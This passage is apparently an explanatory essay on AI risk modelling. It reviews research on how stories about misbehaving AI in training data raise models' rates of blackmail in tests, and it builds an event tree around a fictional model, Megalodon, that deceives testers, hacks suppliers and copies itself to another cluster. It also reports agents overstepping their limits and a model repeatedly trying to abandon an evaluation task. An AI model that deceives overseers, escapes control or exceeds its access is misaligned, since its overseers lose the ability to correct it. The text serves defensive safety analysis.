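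The reasons a character gives may matter more than what it does. When the researchers trained Claude on examples of an AI only resisting temptations like those in the tests, its rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. *The Company Man* would be poor training material by this standard, since its characters justify what they do but have no reason to stop.

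These improvements are mostly in how a model behaves in other invented situations. Anthropic used the methods in its released models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the original tests. But a later model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in July 2026. Kutasov and colleagues had said that their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

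### Should writers hold back?

In 2025, before these experiments, the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responded to critics who thought that scenarios like *AI 2027* could cause what they describe. It argued that later training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does, and pointed out that Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator. It also called anything the group wrote "a drop in the ocean" of training text, and said the effect on models would be much smaller than the benefit of getting people to think about the future.

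The experiments support the argument that one more story has little effect on a model. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of text about bad AI to the main stage of pretraining, roughly the equivalent of 38,000 novels of 100,000 words each. This raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points, so nobody needs to abandon a short story over its possible effect. But a company that trains on the whole genre can't rely on this argument, because it applies only to a single author.

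The argument about later training looks weaker now, since models given identical later training still differed, at 9% and 34%. One reader of the group's post had objected that a model might fall back on characters from its early training text whenever a situation was too unlike its later training. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers explained the blackmail test in much the same way.

The AI Futures Project also argued that if such stories turn out to be harmful, companies should change their training data instead of asking everyone to stop writing them. This seems right, because a company can choose what its model reads, while a writer who stays silent also keeps the warning from people. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes two ways to change the data. A company can filter out stories about harmful AI, which works only if it catches roughly 90% of them,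 or label them as bad examples so that the model learns to recognise similar ones. A commenter on Turner's post wanted websites that discuss misbehaving AI to block the programs that collect training data.

Others are adding good stories. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* mentions a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook for about 5,000 novels in which AI goes well. At 100,000 words each, the novels would total about 650 million tokens. That is more than the 500 million that Tice and colleagues used when they added good documents only near the end of training. They used stories from Silverbook's team in some of their experiments.

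The researchers' own documents often showed an AI considering a bad action and deciding against it, and training on them worked better than removing the subject altogether. People who study how labs fail need the opposite, stories in which somebody makes the wrong choice and the reader can see why. A lab could give *AI 2027* to its safety team but leave it out of the training data.

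## How can a story be turned into a usable threat model?

To decide which safeguards to change after reading *You're Absolutely Right*, a safety team needs to know which events in the story matter, roughly how likely they are, and what would have stopped them. Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo describe a method that helps with part of this in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). They designed it for government policies, but it also works for a lab's safeguards.

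### Asking what happens next

Turner and Kokotajlo suggest testing a proposal by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether every actor has taken its best available action, given what the others are doing. If two countries sign a treaty in the story, for example, the writer has to explain why neither is looking for a way to cheat. The writer then challenges each hopeful assumption, for example by asking what would happen if the chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator.

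One group changed its plans while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. The group realised that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. It went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

One reader objected that leaders such as President Trump often act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project replied that the question is only a sanity check. A plan that needs someone to act against their own interests isn't necessarily bad, but its author should explain why they would. This matters even more inside a lab, where one frightened employee may do something that helps nobody.

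The group published the finished scenario in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries still try to thwart it when they have reason to. This is a sensible way to find out what a good policy could achieve, but it can't show that America would adopt one. A reader of the announcement also noticed that the scenario leaves out the possibility that the US government might take over the AI companies. A lab could easily make similar mistakes by testing a new safeguard in a story where its own executives are always wise.

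Turner and Kokotajlo compare a plausible story to a builder's blueprint. A client should demand one, but it isn't enough to win the contract. They also admit that it is awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI." Such numbers fit more easily in an event tree, a diagram that splits a story into steps and gives each a probability.

### Six steps at Magma

According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a well-formed risk scenario specifies the initial danger, the conditions around it, the later events in causal order, the barriers that might fail, and the final harm. At Magma, the initial danger is Megalodon, a model that will lie and hack once the whole company uses it. The harm could be that Megalodon copies itself to another computing cluster, where staff can't easily stop it. The tree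 should end there, before the disaster that the story leaves unexplained.

The probabilities below are illustrative and are not estimates for any real lab. Each is conditional on the lab having trained such a model and on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | What could stop it | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff give outside testers invented reasoning instead of the real reasoning | Direct access to the original records | 0.3 | 0.1–0.5 |
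| The testers don't object | More time, or a sample of originals to compare | 0.8 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Leaders let the whole company use the model | Testers with the power to delay | 0.9 | 0.8–1.0 |
| An employee hides the first incidents | Automatic alerts when the assistant refuses a request | 0.4 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Nobody else stops the model in time | Colleagues, or suppliers under attack | 0.5 | 0.3–0.7 |
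| The model gets a login and copies itself | A second person's approval | 0.5 | 0.3–0.7 |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.0216, so the chance of this whole sequence is about 2.2%.

The tree leaves out most of the story's details. To decide whether a detail belongs, an analyst can remove it and check whether any probability changes. The analyst can leave out the manager's earlier success at Facebook and the researcher's long struggle to override the assistant. The struggle is one of the most dramatic parts of the story, but another automated check blocks the work anyway. The assistant's refusal has to stay because an alert to the security team then could have ended the story.

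If the employee in a story hides incidents to get a promotion, the threat model should say only that an employee hides incidents. This broader version is at least as likely, and it also covers people who are afraid of being fired or don't want to embarrass a friend. The safeguards are much the same for all of them.

Asking whether everyone has taken their best available action also reveals people the story leaves out. Megalodon attacks Magma's suppliers, who would have good reason to complain, but none of them appear. A victim can be the first to raise the alarm, as Hugging Face was in July 2026. Another reader of Turner and Kokotajlo's post pointed out that every scenario also makes assumptions about who may decide and who can overrule them. *You're Absolutely Right* never makes clear who could switch Megalodon off at five in the morning. A lab should find out who could switch off its own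 systems at that hour.

### Changing one safeguard

If the lab gives outside testers direct access to the model's original records, the researcher's tool can no longer mislead them, so the story can't happen as written. The lab may still be unsafe, because Megalodon could reach the cluster in other ways.

The analyst can find some of the ways the new safeguard could fail by writing out how it would work and asking "what if?" For example, the testers might not be able to make sense of the real reasoning, which was strange from the start, or they might object and the leaders might go ahead anyway. The event tree below includes these possibilities.

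```
The lab has trained a model like Megalodon
|
|-- Testers see INVENTED reasoning (0.3)
|     |-- no objection (0.8) > release (0.9) > later steps (0.10) = 2.2%
|     |-- objection    (0.2) > release (0.5) > later steps (0.10) = 0.3%
|
|-- Testers see REAL reasoning (0.7)
      |-- no objection (0.3) > release (0.9) > later steps (0.05) = 0.9%
      |-- objection    (0.7) > release (0.5) > later steps (0.05) = 1.2%
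```

"Release" here means letting the whole company use the model, and "later steps" combines the last three rows of the table. For invented reasoning, the probabilities in those rows multiply to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. For real reasoning, the product is 0.05, because staff who never built a misleading tool have less to hide, which lowers the chance that somebody hides the incidents from 0.4 to 0.2.

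The four paths add up to 4.6%, and the path in the story accounts for less than half of that. With direct access, all testers see the real reasoning, and the total becomes (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) × 0.05 = 0.031, or 3.1%. Direct access removes about a third of the risk, and it would remove more if the leaders didn't ignore half of the testers' objections.

In a single chain, halving any one probability halves the result, so arithmetic alone isn't enough to decide where to spend money. It helps to look for steps that every path shares and that a lab can change cheaply. Every path here ends with the model getting a login. If requiring a second person to approve new logins to other clusters lowered the last probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the total would fall to 1.9%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also recommends concentrating safeguards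 on the bottlenecks found with a detailed risk model.

The last step may also consist of many smaller ones. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) treats an agent's work as a series of attempts, any of which may end in success, a safe stop or an escape. If Megalodon has a 5% chance of reaching the cluster on each independent try, its overall chance is about 19% after four tries and about 51% after 14 (1 − 0.95¹⁴). A rule that suspends a model after its fourth blocked attempt might therefore help as much as the rule about logins, and it would work even when no colleague is awake.

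### A dull version and a version in which the lab copes

The tree still relies heavily on the story's plot, because somebody hides the incidents in every path. The analyst can test this reliance by writing a version without a culprit or a secret. In this version, an employee reports Megalodon's first incidents immediately. The on-call staff investigate, decide that an eager new model is bound to break a few things, and leave it running, and two days later it copies itself.

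A story in which the lab receives an honest report but leaves the model running is hardly worth reading as fiction, but it is quite believable. The tree leaves out this possibility because it assumes that an honest report always ends the danger. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alarm on 27 June 2026. If the lab leaves the model running after 20% of honest reports, and the model then has the same 0.5 chance of copying itself, the total rises by about five percentage points, from 4.6% to 9.6%.

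| Safeguard | Total without the dull version | Total with it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| Testers get the original records | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| Leaders release the model after only 10% of objections | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| A second person approves logins to other clusters | 1.9% | 3.8% |

Original records look slightly more useful than the power to delay if the analyst leaves out honest mistakes, but clearly less useful if the analyst includes them. Someone who had read only the story would probably have chosen the records, because the story is about a deception. Approval for logins looks most useful in both cases, though it might not if the model could easily find a route that needed no login.

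The analyst should also write a version in which the lab copes. At 4:17 a.m. the assistant refuses to forge the records, and an alert wakes the security officer on duty, who suspends Megalodon that morning. The launch slips by a month. This ending needs only one alert and one person with the authority to act, so the analyst can check whether the lab has both. If it does, the analyst should lower the estimated probability that nobody stops the model.

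For a modest proposal, Turner and Kokotajlo suggest finding a scenario in which the proposal makes a difference, then asking how far the writer had to depart from their usual expectations to get there. The same question helps with the version in which the lab copes. If the lab survives only because a supplier happens to phone at the right minute, the writer hasn't identified a safeguard.

Governments already write several versions of a scenario for this purpose. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. It leaves out any new action by the UK government so that officials can test their policies against each future. A lab could do the same with Magma by varying whether the model's reasoning is readable and how close competitors are, then looking for safeguards that help in most versions.

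### Evidence from outside the story

So far the analyst has invented all the numbers, but past cases can improve some of them. Bouke collected 22 public reports from January 2025 to September 2026 of agents acting, or trying to act, outside the limits their operators had set. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, three in environments connected with training or evaluation, and one in ordinary use. In 19 of the 22, the agent had an open route to the internet or another outside system, and eight involved an exposed or shared password or key.

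These figures are a reason to pay attention to logins and network access, which take up very little of *You're Absolutely Right*. They can't be used to estimate how often a model like Megalodon escapes, because nobody knows how many agents had an open route and didn't take it, or how many incidents remain secret. Bouke's table has no column for whether staff hid anything, so evidence for the 0.4 must come from other sources, perhaps companies in older industries.

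One case suggests that an analyst should have a good reason for assuming that a lab will notice a problem within hours. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. The company detected this on 11 August, 54 days later, and disclosed it on 24 September.

The analyst should also decide in advance what early sign would count against the story. For example, the next ten minor incidents at the lab might all reach the security team the same day. If employees hid 40% of incidents, the chance of ten reports in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If they hid only 10%, it would be about 35%. Ten reports would therefore favour the 10% figure by nearly 60 to 1. But the lab has to find the incidents independently, for example in automatic logs, because counting only the incidents that employees report would always give a perfect reporting rate.

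Somebody who has worked at a lab should then criticise the tree. It is better to ask them who would see each step, what that person could do about it, and whether they would have to wake anyone up than to ask whether the story feels realistic, which invites a vague answer. The critic might say at once that no employee can hand over a login because every login needs a physical key. Current employees may be too ready to defend their employer and former ones too ready to attack it, so it is worth asking both.

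If several experts are available, the analyst should collect their estimates separately before they talk. Murray and colleagues do this, then have the experts discuss their reasons and estimate again. Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, and a computer then draws values from the ranges thousands of times to show how much the result varies.

### When the numbers mislead

The 2.2% figure means little because the ranges in the first table are so wide. The chance of the story is 0.1% if every probability is at the bottom of its range and 13% if every probability is at the top. An expert could defend each step behind either result, even though the two differ more than a hundredfold.

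A careless lab could easily have high values for all six probabilities. Suppose half of all labs are careful, with every probability at the bottom of its range, and half are careless, with every probability at the top. The average for each step then equals the figure in the table. Multiplying those averages gives 2.2%, but the true average across the labs is about 6.7%, three times as high.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that people who model AI risks usually assume that probabilities are independent and rarely have good grounds for it. A model with six steps has 15 pairs of probabilities that might rise and fall together, and one with ten has 45, which is a good reason to stop at about six. When data are poor, adding detail can make a model look more accurate while making its result depend on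 more guesses.

Comparisons between safeguards are often more reliable than the totals. In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) built a five-step model based on the attack on Hugging Face, with probabilities they acknowledged were assumptions. They ran it 300 times, changing every coefficient by up to 25%. Combining several strong safeguards always ranked best, and weak safeguards always ranked worst. This is a useful check on the numbers, but every run used the same five steps, so the check couldn't reveal a missing path. At Magma, one missing path changed the order of two safeguards.

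Nobody can calculate the probability of a failure they haven't imagined. Bouke describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abandon a task during an evaluation. The command for doing so was misconfigured and didn't work, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Hardly any writer would think of this failure, although AI thrillers often feature models that refuse to stop. A premortem with people who know the systems might identify a few more failures like this, but never all of them.

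An analyst can also start from the organisation instead of a chain of events. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a generic AI company that uses its own models internally. In one of its methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the analyst maps who controls each part of a system and what information they get back. At Magma, the analyst would ask who hears about the assistant's refusals, without first having to imagine a forger. The method also handles loops better, such as when a tool's popularity makes leaders trust the model more, which makes the tool more popular. The results still depend on an accurate picture of the company, which outsiders seldom have.

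Nobody can use past outcomes to check which numbers are right, because the catastrophes these models describe haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues note that a set of scenarios covering only part of the danger gives a lower bound on the risk. That may be enough to choose between two safeguards, but it isn't enough to show that a lab is safe. The difference has legal consequences. Under the EU's Code of Practice for AI, developers of the most advanced models are asked to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, a term the Code doesn't define. If a regulator set a limit of 5%, Magma could pass by submitting the tree without the dull version and reporting a risk of 4.6%.
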